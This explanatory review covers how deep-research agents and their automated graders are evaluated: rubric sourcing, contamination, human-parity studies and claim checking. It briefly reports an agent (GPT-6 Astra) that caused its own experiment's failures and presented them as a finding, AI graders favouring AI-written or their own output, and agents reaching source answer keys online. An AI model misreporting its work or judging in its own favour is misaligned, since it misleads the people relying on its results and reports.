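Suppose each result has three checks. A report meets all three with its figures for the company's cheap gas field, scores 0 on the cost comparison because it incurs the penalty for using the industry average, and meets one of the three checks on whether the advantage will last. Its score for the question is (1 + 0 + 1/3) / 3, or 44%. The low score shows the client where the report falls short, since the company's advantage might disappear in a comparison with its closest rival.

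The average report covers 54% of its type's questions in the median type, with averages ranging from 14% to 83% across types. Wang and colleagues call a question "consensus" if most reports of its type address it, and "differentiating" otherwise. Coverage is 68% for consensus questions and 28% for differentiating ones. The 54% figure falls only to 53% when a report is not counted in deciding which questions recur.

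This doesn't mean that analysts omit half of what they should include, because the reports deal with different companies and serve different purposes. Coverage is 73% for reports on individual companies but only 33% for retrospective reviews. It is also higher in the longest third of reports (63%) than in the shortest (50%). An analyst may also have skipped a question because it was irrelevant to that company. Still, a rubric based on one report would contain only some of the questions analysts regularly ask, and its readers couldn't tell which omissions were deliberate.

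Wang and colleagues then tested how much the choice of report affects scores. Each task came from one report, so they rescored the agents using only the questions in that report. For comparison, they drew random sets with the same number of questions, and random sets that also matched the mix of consensus and differentiating questions.

| Questions used | Change in average score | Tau with the full ranking |
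|---|---|---|
| Those in the task's source report | +10.5 points | 0.60 |
| Random, same number | +1.2 points | 0.81 |
| Random, same number and mix | +5.6 points | 0.74 |

About half of the 10.5 points arises because source reports contain more consensus questions, and agents do better on those. The remaining 4.9 points are consistent with the idea that a task written from a report steers agents towards whatever the report emphasises. A benchmark that takes both its task and its rubric from one article could therefore give higher scores than a broader standard would. The higher score isn't necessarily wrong, because the source report may have ignored a question that didn't matter for that company, and the broader standard would then penalise agents for sensibly ignoring it too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

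With ten agents, a tau of 0.60 means that nine of the 45 pairs changed order. The agents ranked third to seventh were within 1.5 points of one another, so small changes could reorder them. About one in twenty of the random sets with the same mix gave a tau below 0.56. The result is good evidence that rankings based on a single report are unstable, but weaker evidence that the source report causes the instability.

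Adding reports helps quickly. The next table uses randomly chosen reports of each type, not the one behind the task.

| Reports per type | Questions covered | Tau with the full ranking | Average rise in scores | Leader changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 4.6 points | 24% of draws |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 2.0 points | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.3 points | 0% |

Part of this improvement comes from having more questions. A random set of questions the same size as the three-report set already has a tau of 0.89. The percentages measure how much of RubricAtlas's own list each set recovers, and some types have only ten reports, so ten recover everything by definition. Analysts in another field may also vary more. Wang and colleagues split each type's reports into two random halves and ranked the agents using each half. The rankings had a tau of 0.84, and the same agent came first every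 time.

These experiments filtered an existing list of questions rather than building a new rubric from each report, so the 10.5 points is not an estimate of how far off DeepResearch Bench II's scores are. That benchmark's criteria require particular facts, and two experts could differ more on those than on which broad questions to address.

### Complete but unsound

The third step of the argument assumes that a report is good if it covers the right points. RubricAtlas provides unusually direct evidence on this assumption because Wang and colleagues scored completeness and argument validity separately.

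One experiment tested whether the completeness score responds to missing analysis. Every passage that answered a chosen question was deleted from 30 reports, and 27 of the questions were usable. The average score for these questions fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the grader, and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT-6-luna. Scores for questions that had lost no text changed by about 0.03, the same as when a grader rescored an unchanged report. This is good evidence that the score depends on the relevant analysis, though it did not fall for seven of the 27 questions under DeepSeek and five under GPT.

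Padding the same reports didn't clearly help. Adding 40% more text, either irrelevant or repeated, raised scores by 0 to 1.1 points compared with regrading the original. With 30 reports, the test can rule out only gains above about 3 points. It also didn't include relevant but empty prose, the padding a client is most likely to meet. Longer reports generally did score higher, and doubling the length was associated with a gain of about 6 points under DeepSeek and 4 under GPT, but longer reports may contain more analysis.

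The two graders agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 checks, for a kappa of 0.71. The paper's first author, a finance graduate student who had helped design the framework, judged 300 of these checks without seeing the graders' answers. The author agreed with DeepSeek on 74.3% (kappa 0.49) and with GPT on 71.7% (kappa 0.43). By design, the sample included many checks on which the graders disagreed. Reweighting it to match the full data raises the author's agreement to 81.3% with DeepSeek and 78.2% with GPT.

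Where both graders marked a point as missing, the author found it in 22 cases out of 100. Where both marked it as present, the author disagreed in 9 out of 100. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the author's rate of disagreement with the graders' shared verdicts was about 15%. Two models can therefore agree with a kappa of 0.71 and still share many mistakes, though one person's verdicts can also be wrong.

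The author also checked 297 cases in which the model had assigned a report's question to one of the shared questions. The match was faithful in 77.8% of cases, partial in 15.2%, and wrong in 7.1%. The author then compared 20 pairs of reports, called seven ties, and preferred the report with the higher completeness score in eight of the other 13. These are too few comparisons to show whether completeness follows expert preference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is no substitute for independent experts.

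Agreement was far lower on argument validity. The graders judged the same reports against ten general rules covering problems such as overstated causal claims, missing steps in an inference and calculations that a reader can't check. The median kappa was 0.16, and the highest, for calculations, was 0.29. DeepSeek flagged 341 questions on whether sources were qualified to support a claim and GPT flagged 25, with only eight in common.

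| | Completeness | Argument flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on single verdicts (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.16 (median of ten rules) |
| Agreement on the ranking of agents (tau) | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The comparison isn't entirely even, because flaws are rarer than met checks, which tends to lower kappa, and DeepSeek used a lower reasoning setting for flaws than for completeness. The wording probably matters too, since "Does the report name competitors?" has a clear answer, while a grader has to judge when a claim counts as overstated. Whatever the cause, Wang and colleagues left the flaws out of the main score. A report on the gas producer could therefore get full marks if it named three competitors, compared them on suitable figures and listed the threats to the company's advantage, even if it drew the wrong conclusion from that evidence.

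### When the source is incomplete, out of date or wrong

In an invented task about a city's buses, the source article, from 2022, reports that passenger numbers fell by 12% because fares rose. Two of the criteria are "states that passenger numbers fell by 12%" and "attributes the fall to higher fares". An agent finds that the transport authority has since corrected the figure to 9%. It also finds that numbers fell mainly on routes with fewer buses, and hardly at all on routes where only the fare changed. The agent's report is better than the article but fails both criteria, while a report that repeats the article passes both.

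The safeguards in DeepResearch Bench II might not catch an error in the source article. Applying the criteria to the article tests whether the model copied it correctly, so an accurately copied error passes. The experts' instructions also required them to keep factual criteria consistent with the article. To correct an error, an expert who noticed it would have to depart from the document everyone else was using as the standard.

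Li and colleagues handle articles that are merely old by putting a time limit in the task. One task on managing investments with AI, for example, covers methods only up to April 2024. The limit makes the criteria fair, but the task then tests whether an agent can reconstruct an earlier state of knowledge, while a client in December 2026 would usually want current knowledge. A date limit also doesn't help with corrections, because an agent that finds the revised bus figure has better information about 2022.

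Valid analysis that the original author didn't make is harder to grade. DeepResearch Bench II instructs the model to write tasks whose ideal answer is "as similar as possible to the human article", and to check that the conclusions are similar. The model is allowed to avoid the more subjective parts of an article, but a valid argument that isn't in the article still gets no credit unless it happens to meet some other criterion.

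Other benchmarks give reports more room to differ from an analyst's. For open-ended tasks such as recommendations, *LifeSearch* scores how thoroughly a report compares the options and whether it respects the user's constraints. It makes criteria about specific examples optional unless the task asks for them. Luan and colleagues draw their criteria from AI reports, so an agent's analysis could become a criterion even if no analyst had made it. RubricAtlas would let the bus report reach its own conclusion, but it gives no credit for a question that analysts rarely ask.

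Criteria that contain the answer can catch a false figure, but they also repeat the source's errors and reflect its date and point of view. If criteria only name the analysis required, they go out of date more slowly and allow other conclusions, but a false figure can pass. A sensible rubric would include the answer for facts that someone has confirmed in a second source, and name only the analysis for explanations and recommendations.

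### When an agent finds the source

An agent that finds the source article online has nearly the whole answer key. Li and colleagues therefore told agents not to use the article, and the grader gave no credit for a criterion if the supporting sentence cited it. This happened for 0.2% of criteria with Grok's agent and 13.2% with Qwen's, and averaged 3.6% across eight agents.

These rates count only open use of the article. An agent could read it, follow its references and cite those instead. The developers of a benchmark usually can't see what a commercial agent has read, so Li and colleagues recommend blocking the articles in the search tool itself. Wang and colleagues ran all ten agents in their own set-up and could inspect the logs. The source report's title turned up in 53 of 980 runs, or 5.4%. The reports from those runs scored 0.7 points lower than otherwise expected, with an interval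 from −3.5 to +2.1, so there was no sign of an advantage. Pooling probably also helps, because one source report covers only part of the rubric and the checks don't contain its conclusions.

The danger is greater when a page contains the exact answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied medical questions with fixed answers. Google's agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from one popular test. In the study's main experiments, which used the Tongyi agent, accuracy was generally above 95% once the agent had found the answer, and finding answers inflated overall accuracy by up to 4%. The effect on reports could be larger, because one article may reveal fifty answers, or smaller, because the agent still has to select and organise them. The study recommends isolated search environments,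 open search logs and restricted access to test questions.

Blocking the source also makes the task less realistic. An analyst asked about solid-state batteries would first look for a good recent review, and a client would expect the analyst to read it. A benchmark that blocks the review therefore tests whether an agent can rebuild it from other material, which is useful but not quite what clients pay analysts to do.

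### Common practice and better practice

Taking criteria from one article per task is common. DeepResearch Bench II does this, and according to Wang and colleagues, ResearchQA does too, using one survey article per question. The LongCat team also builds some of its training tasks from single articles, but uses software to check each factual criterion against other sources. The software keeps the criterion if another source fully supports it, and otherwise marks it for revision or removal. Support from another source shows that an agent could have found the fact without the original article. It also offers some protection against errors in that article, provided the other source didn't copy them.

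Where several reports exist on similar questions, developers should pool them, since even three are much better than one. Experts should then add anything that every report missed and remove what the particular client wouldn't need. Developers can do both and still use published reports, which are a cheap source of real professional practice.

Developers could also measure how much two experts' reports overlap before they interpret an agent's 50% score as a gap between the agent and experts. A first attempt could use two of the 132 articles in DeepResearch Bench II that both review metals for the tiny wires inside computer chips. Grading each article with the other's rubric, on the criteria that fit both tasks, would give a rough estimate of how an expert would score on another expert's answer key.

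## Comparing AI reports directly with professionals' work

To learn how well experts would do an agent's task, someone has to give them the same task and have judges compare their work with the agent's. Published articles can't show this, because experts wrote them for their own purposes.

### What human parity means

An AI system has reached human parity on a set of tasks if judges comparing its reports with those of a particular group of people prefer each equally often. The AI's share of wins is then 50%, with a tie counted as half a win. A full claim of parity also includes the time, tools and instructions the people had, who the judges were, and whether they knew which report came from the AI.

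Suppose a pension fund asks whether to buy a stake in a toll road, and judges give an agent's reports a 50% share. The meaning of that share depends on whose reports the agent's were compared with.

| The agent's rival | What a 50% share would mean |
|---|---|
| A junior analyst with one afternoon | The agent can stand in for a quick first look |
| The same analyst with two weeks | The agent matches a beginner's finished work |
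| A transport economist with two weeks | The agent matches a specialist's finished work |
| The same economist, who can also use the agent | The economist adds nothing, on average, to what the agent does alone |

The meaning of a 50% result also depends on who the judges are. From other transport economists, it is evidence that the agent's analysis is sound, but from the fund's trustees, it could also mean that they didn't notice the agent misreading the traffic forecasts. If the judges know which report is the agent's, their general opinion of AI also affects the result.

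Some studies report a win-or-tie rate, on which parity is above 50% if there are any ties. Two equally good analysts who tie on 20% of tasks each win 40%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. An agent with the same share of ties and a win-or-tie rate of 50% would have won 30% of comparisons and lost 50%.

Careless judging also makes the AI and the professionals look more evenly matched than they are. If judges pick the wrong report with probability e, regardless of who wrote it, and the AI's report is really better in a share p of pairs, the AI's observed share is e + (1 − 2e)p.

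| AI's report is really better in | Observed share if judges err 10% of the time | Observed share if judges err 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 18% | 34% |
| 30% of pairs | 34% | 42% |
| 50% of pairs | 50% | 50% |
| 70% of pairs | 66% | 58% |

If judges guessed every time, every system would appear to match human analysts. Small studies can also make a system look equal to people when it isn't. If an agent wins 10 of 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 30% to 70%, so the study has found no difference but hasn't shown that the agent matches people.

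### Professionals in 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* is a large blind comparison of this kind. Professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation (14 on average) each supplied a request based on their own work and the deliverable that answered it. One task for accountants concerns the profits and losses of a music tour. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and experts graded a public subset of 220, with five tasks per occupation. The professionals estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average.

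Graders from the same occupation saw the request and any accompanying files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. This gives nearly 2,000 comparisons per model, but they cover only 220 tasks.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The professionals won the other 52.4% outright, and Claude won less than 47.6% outright, since that figure includes ties. OpenAI described the best models as approaching industry experts in quality. That is fair as a description of the trend, because the win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

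The average also hides large differences by sector and task length. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Results for any one occupation are based on only five tasks.

The instructions also affected the result. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. People who commission research often don't know which data matter, so results from the full requests probably overstate how well an agent would do with a client's vague question.

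Research agents work under few of these conditions. About two thirds of the tasks came with at least one file, and the deliverables included spreadsheets and slides. GPT-5 did best on text-only deliverables, but win rates were low for all models.

The Remote Labor Index also compares AI with paid professionals, but AI scores much lower on it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The two benchmarks tested different systems, so the gap between 47.6%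 and 2.5% doesn't come from the tasks alone.

### Replacing the expert judges

OpenAI's expert comparisons cover models from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Keeping these comparisons up to date is expensive because experts have to judge every new model. An automated judge is the obvious substitute. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI deliverables with the professionals' on GDPval tasks.

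OpenAI trained an automated grader for *GDPval* and reports that the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures count a comparison as half an agreement when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%.

A grader that always chose the professional would do better still. The four OpenAI models in the paper's cost analysis have an average win rate of 29%, so on those models it would agree with the experts about 71% of the time, or a few points less if the win rates leave out ties. The comparison is rough because the trained grader's 66% also covers other companies' models, but it means that 66% is little evidence that the grader can tell good work from bad. OpenAI did not use chance-corrected statistics because it considered them less directly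 applicable to ordered verdicts, although Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered data.

For a claim about parity, the direction of the grader's mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose experts prefer the AI's work in 40 of 100 pairs, and a grader agrees with them on 70. If 20 of its 30 mistakes favour the AI and 10 favour the professional, it will count 50 wins for each side. The apparent parity would result entirely from the grader's mistakes, even though it agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with each other.

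There is some evidence that AI graders err in favour of AI work. OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and OpenAI links this to earlier findings that models favour their own responses. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

The check in *Joules-to-GDP* is too small to rule this out. Its judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 84%. All 32 comparisons involved one AI system, GLM 5.2. Three automated judges from different companies agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but all three could favor AI writing.

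Comparing AI systems only with each other avoids the need for a professional's report, but it can't establish parity with professionals. One test in the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. A high rating means that a system beats its rivals, but it doesn't show how the system compares with people unless human work is included in the same comparisons.

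### A firm's standard for its own employees

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

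The score is the share of rubric items met. The items are those on which Epoch would judge an employee, and 100% means Epoch would be willing to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier items. A manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces.

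GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader could easily have missed the mistake, and would have given the report full marks if the rubric covered only whether it described its results and drew a conclusion.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

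That difference is somewhat uncertain. If the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 11 tasks used in October would give a 95% interval of about 17 points either way, which only just excludes a tie. The tasks also come from a single organisation, and other employers might rank the models differently.

Hong also found that two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. AI can therefore match a contractor at a kind of work while falling below the standard for an employee, so whether it "matches people" at a task depends on which people are meant.

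No model met the standard on any task, but this result depends partly on which tasks were kept. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but it will always make AI look worse than a fixed sample of the staff's work would.

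Grading models against a standard set for employees also doesn't measure how well employees meet it. Reviewers often correct people's first drafts, and the models had only one attempt. Hong and colleagues directly compare a designer's clean chart with Fable 5.1's cluttered one, but only for a single task. Fable 5.2's score of 82% would be close to parity if employees' unaided first attempts averaged 85% on the same rubrics, though neither would be ready to publish. If the employees averaged 98%, the model would be well behind.

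### Expert grades without a human rival

The same gap makes expert-graded rubrics in consulting hard to interpret. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three research agents on 70 tasks that consulting specialists had written. Each task came with two to four files. The specialists planted traps in the material, such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicts the main text, and included at least one calculation in which the obvious shortcut gives a wrong answer.

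Former consultants from leading firms scored each response from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. Each response also underwent about 15 task-specific pass-or-fail checks. To be acceptable, it needed an average score of at least 2.5, no zeros, and a pass on at least 80% of the checks. OpenAI's agent met this standard on 11 of the 70 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's agent each met it on nine.

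These figures are useful to a consulting firm because they suggest that about six in seven responses would need more work. They don't show that consultants would do better, since no consultant's answers were graded the same way, and a consultant with an hour for the task might also miss the footnote.

Agents may also fall for planted traps more or less often than people do, depending on which mistakes the task writers had in mind. Part of the review process for APEX-Agents, another benchmark with consulting tasks, used language models to make tasks harder. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, it is unclear how far this made the tasks unlike real work. If the changes targeted what is difficult for models, even a fair comparison with a human on those tasks would understate how well AI does on ordinary ones.

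### Whether the people were any good

An agent can match human professionals because those professionals were hurried, badly paid or average. This is less of a problem for *GDPval* than for most possible comparisons. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks, and each task received five human reviews on average. The professionals also had an advantage over the models, because each had supplied the request and presumably knew what was wanted.

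With only one human deliverable per task, nobody can tell how much professionals differ. Clients who can choose their analyst may care more about the best professional than the average one, and the best is a much higher standard. If an agent and three equally able professionals each write a report, and the judges allow no ties, the agent's report will lose to the best of the other three 75% of the time.

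Having two professionals do every task would be expensive, but comparing their reports would show how often people tie and how often judges disagree. The agent's results could then be compared with the results between two people.

### Whether the judges were really blind

Even with names removed, experts may have guessed from the writing which work came from a model. OpenAI acknowledges that its own models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

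Recognising an AI's work could bias judges either way, since some distrust AI and others are impressed by it, and the effect may not be small. Suppose an agent should win 50% of comparisons on quality, but judges recognise its work in half the pairs. If they choose the professional in one in five of the recognised pairs that the agent should have won, its share of wins falls to 45%. People might mistake a gap of that size for a difference in quality.

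OpenAI left style and content unchanged so that experts would judge what the model had produced. This was reasonable because a client receives the report with its style intact. Rewriting everything in one format can also damage a report, as may have happened to Elicit's in the study by Hwang and colleagues. An easier precaution is to ask judges, after they have chosen, which report they think came from the AI. If their preferences are the same whether or not they guessed correctly, recognizing the AI's report probably had little effect on their choices.

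### Whether the preferred report was more accurate

Experts can prefer a report that is less accurate. In *GDPval*, GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, which included following instructions carefully and calculating correctly, but Claude Opus 4.1, with its better formatting and layout, won or tied against professionals' work more often. OpenAI grouped the experts' reasons for rejecting a model's work and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

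Appearance matters in professional work. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced had black squares in place of some characters, which no client would accept from an analyst. After OpenAI prompted the model to check its files, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also covered correctness, so better appearance may not explain the whole gain.

Experts see a visible defect such as a black square at once, but they may miss a wrong growth rate on page nine. OpenAI's graders took 109 minutes on average to review a deliverable for the first time, while producing one took nearly seven hours, so they can't have redone much of the analysis. Descriptions of GPT-5 as accurate also come from the graders' comments, which can't include errors they missed.

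A preference also records a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one the same way, as a loss. OpenAI had other experts rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. About half the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% the expert disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. Another 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use by this measure. The true figure could be higher, because a deliverable can beat a professional's and still be unusable if both are bad.

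A comparison is more informative if it assesses preference, accuracy and fitness for use separately. Judges can choose the report they prefer. Other experts, without knowing who wrote each report, can check a sample of important claims and calculations in both and decide whether each is fit to use. The pass-or-fail checks that Asthana and colleagues combined with consultants' ratings would suit this purpose if consultants' own reports had to pass them too. An agent that won half its comparisons but made twice as many serious errors as the professionals would then not be judged their equal.

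## Whether graders can detect false claims and unsound reasoning

Checking a report for accuracy involves four questions about each important claim: whether it has a citation, whether the cited source supports it, whether it is true, and whether the report's conclusion follows from it. A single accuracy score can merge all four. Take an invented sentence from an analyst's report:

"Sales of electric buses in Poland doubled in 2025 (*Bus Industry Weekly*), so the battery maker Voltara will double its revenue."

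The trade magazine does report that sales doubled, but it compared a full year with nine months, and official registrations rose by only 30%. The conclusion wouldn't follow even if sales had doubled, because Voltara sells most of its batteries to shipbuilders.

| Property | What a grader needs in order to check it | The bus sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has a citation | The report | passes |
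| The source supports the claim | The cited page | passes |
| The claim is true | Independent evidence | fails |
| The conclusion follows | Knowledge of what else affects the outcome | fails |

*DeepResearch Bench* and many similar benchmarks check only the first two. Some newer ones, such as *CompareDR* (2026), include separate verdicts on support and truth.

### How claim checking works

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* uses a typical procedure. A language model extracts the report's factual claims and lists the web addresses cited for each. Software fetches the pages, and a cheaper model summarises them. An automated grader then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence.

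Suppose a report makes ten claims and supplies 12 citations for eight of them. Nine citations support their claims at least partly, and six claims have full support.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 9 supporting citations / 12 citations | 75% |
| Citation recall | 6 fully supported claims / 10 claims | 60% |
| Full support among cited claims only | 6 / 8 | 75% |

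Hwang and colleagues calculate precision within each claim before averaging, so a claim with five citations counts the same as a claim with one. The denominator also affects the score. If the agent deleted the citations from its two unsupported claims, precision would rise to 100%, while recall would stay at 60%.

A grader can miss problems both when it extracts claims and when it checks them. The extraction step in *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for checking answers about scientific papers, recovered 88% of the claims people had marked in one collection, and later steps can't check the claims it missed. *GANDR* (2026), a legal claim checker, found 87.5% of the claims two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, but the annotators saw only claims the software had already extracted. If both rates applied to one system, it would catch about 77% of the claims that needed attention.

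Graders do well when given the relevant passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gave a grader 70 medical claims, each with a word-for-word quotation from its source. The grader agreed with two annotators (kappas of 0.81 and 0.86) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85).

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They took a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims, then gave eight graders 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source. One altered claim describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, as a finite sum. The calculus textbook it cites is relevant but contradicts the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum. The graders' F1 scores for judging whether sources supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to establish which grader was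 best.

Similar F1 scores can still hide quite different mistakes. The published F1 and kappa figures imply roughly these error rates:

| Grader | F1 | Bad citations accepted | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 3% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.72 | 10% | 19% |

At these rates, in a report with 80 good citations and 20 bad ones, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch nearly all the bad ones but also reject about 26 good ones, so more than half its warnings would be false alarms. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own. The correct labels started as verdicts from six language models, including two of the graders being tested. A person reviewed all of them, but if all six models made the same mistake, the reviewer would have had to notice it unprompted.

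### What citation checks miss

A citation check can't detect a false claim if the source contains the same error. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote true and false versions of 15 claims, each with citations that supported it. They then gradually replaced the true versions with the false ones. The score from DeepResearch Bench's citation check didn't change, even when every claim was false. A grader that searched for independent evidence gave lower scores as the number of false claims rose.

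Good citations don't guarantee accuracy either. When Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open-source research agents, the one with the best citations had the lowest score for factual accuracy.

| Agent | Citation score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.8 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 55.1 |

Claims without citations need a different kind of check. DEER traces some of them to sources cited earlier in the report, but its judgments of whether a source supports a claim are unreliable. A grader could also rely on its own knowledge, which may be out of date or incomplete. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a grader that called a real figure fabricated in one report but did not object to the same figure in a rival report.

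Omitted evidence is harder to detect because the report contains no claim about it for the extractor to find. A report on a new drug could cite three small trials in which the drug worked, leave out a large trial in which it failed, and still score 100% on both citation precision and recall. A grader would have to research the question independently to notice the missing trial.

Searching does help graders detect outdated reports. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 fast-changing subjects, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States, and had a model write reports as if its knowledge ended at different dates. Reports with information up to January 2025 scored 50.04 for comprehensiveness under RACE, DeepResearch Bench's grading method, and reports with information up to December 2025 scored 50.02. A grader that first searched for current facts and turned them into a checklist gave the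 January reports 45 and the December reports 79. A checklist of recent facts was bound to favour recent reports, but a client asking about current law would want a grader to favour them.

### DeepFact: specialists and a hidden answer key

A benchmark needs correct answers to test whether a grader can recognise false claims, and these usually come from specialists. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the specialists were right.

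The team recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student wrote six research questions on their speciality, and three AI research systems wrote reports in response. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system, and judged about 40 claims in each. The team had selected these claims for their importance and their risk of being wrong.

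The final test set has 621 claims. For 143 of them, the team knew the answer and hid it from the specialists. The team had made 120 of these wrong by altering a sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or attributing a finding to the wrong paper. The other 23 were narrow claims that a model and a person had checked against their sources. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

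Working without AI help, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Because 120 of the claims were planted errors, calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, though the specialists couldn't have used that strategy because they didn't know that most of the claims were false. They made 56 mistakes, at most 23 of them on true claims, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors. The 60.8% mainly measures how well specialists notice errors in plausible sentences. It doesn't estimate their accuracy on a typical report, in which most claims would be sound.

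### Disputing and revising the labels

Huang and colleagues then let automated checkers challenge the specialists' labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A checker judges every claim and gives its reasons.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict and its evidence as a challenge.
3. An auditor, in this case the specialist, compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label and keeps or replaces the label.
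4. The team scores the checker against the revised labels.

The specialists went through three rounds, each with a stronger checker. They knew that their own labels and the checker's could be wrong, but they didn't know how good the checker was.

| Round | Checker | Specialists' accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | none | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
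| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

In round 1, the checker was right on 104 of the 143 hidden claims (73%). The specialists were right on 80.4% after seeing its evidence, so they didn't just copy its verdicts. They corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes and rightly rejected the checker's verdict on 19 claims, while the checker misled them on four. The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the unaided round.

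Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again. The size of this effect is unknown because the study had no comparison group that rechecked its work without a checker. The procedure also misses errors that the specialist and the checker share, because only disagreements lead to a review. In round 1, both were wrong on 16 hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of them.

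If a benchmark had used the specialists' unaided labels for the hidden claims as its answer key, a perfect grader would have scored only 60.8%, and a less accurate grader that made the same errors as the specialists could have scored higher.

Expert labels in established collections have similar problems. Huang and colleagues examined cases where their checker disagreed with SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. One claim SciFact labels true is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study cited as evidence found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its data suggest that one rare variant increases the risk, as other research has found. In ExpertQA, a collection of questions and answers labelled by experts, new experts re-examined 30 disputed claims without seeing the original labels and sided with the checker on 28. These experts could use AI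 tools, which may have influenced their judgments. Also, reviewing only disputed claims can hardly lower a checker's score, because it leaves out cases where the checker and the label are both wrong.

Benchmark developers should therefore audit expert labels before treating them as correct. They can hide claims with known answers among those the experts label, record the reason for each label, and review disputed labels along with a random sample of undisputed ones.

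The automated checker still makes many mistakes. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 was right on 83.4% of the test claims, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative. Labeling every claim as supported would have been right about 60% of the time. The checker's published precision and recall imply that it accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because versions of the checker helped revise the labels used to score it. It also cost $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims.

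### Whether the conclusion follows

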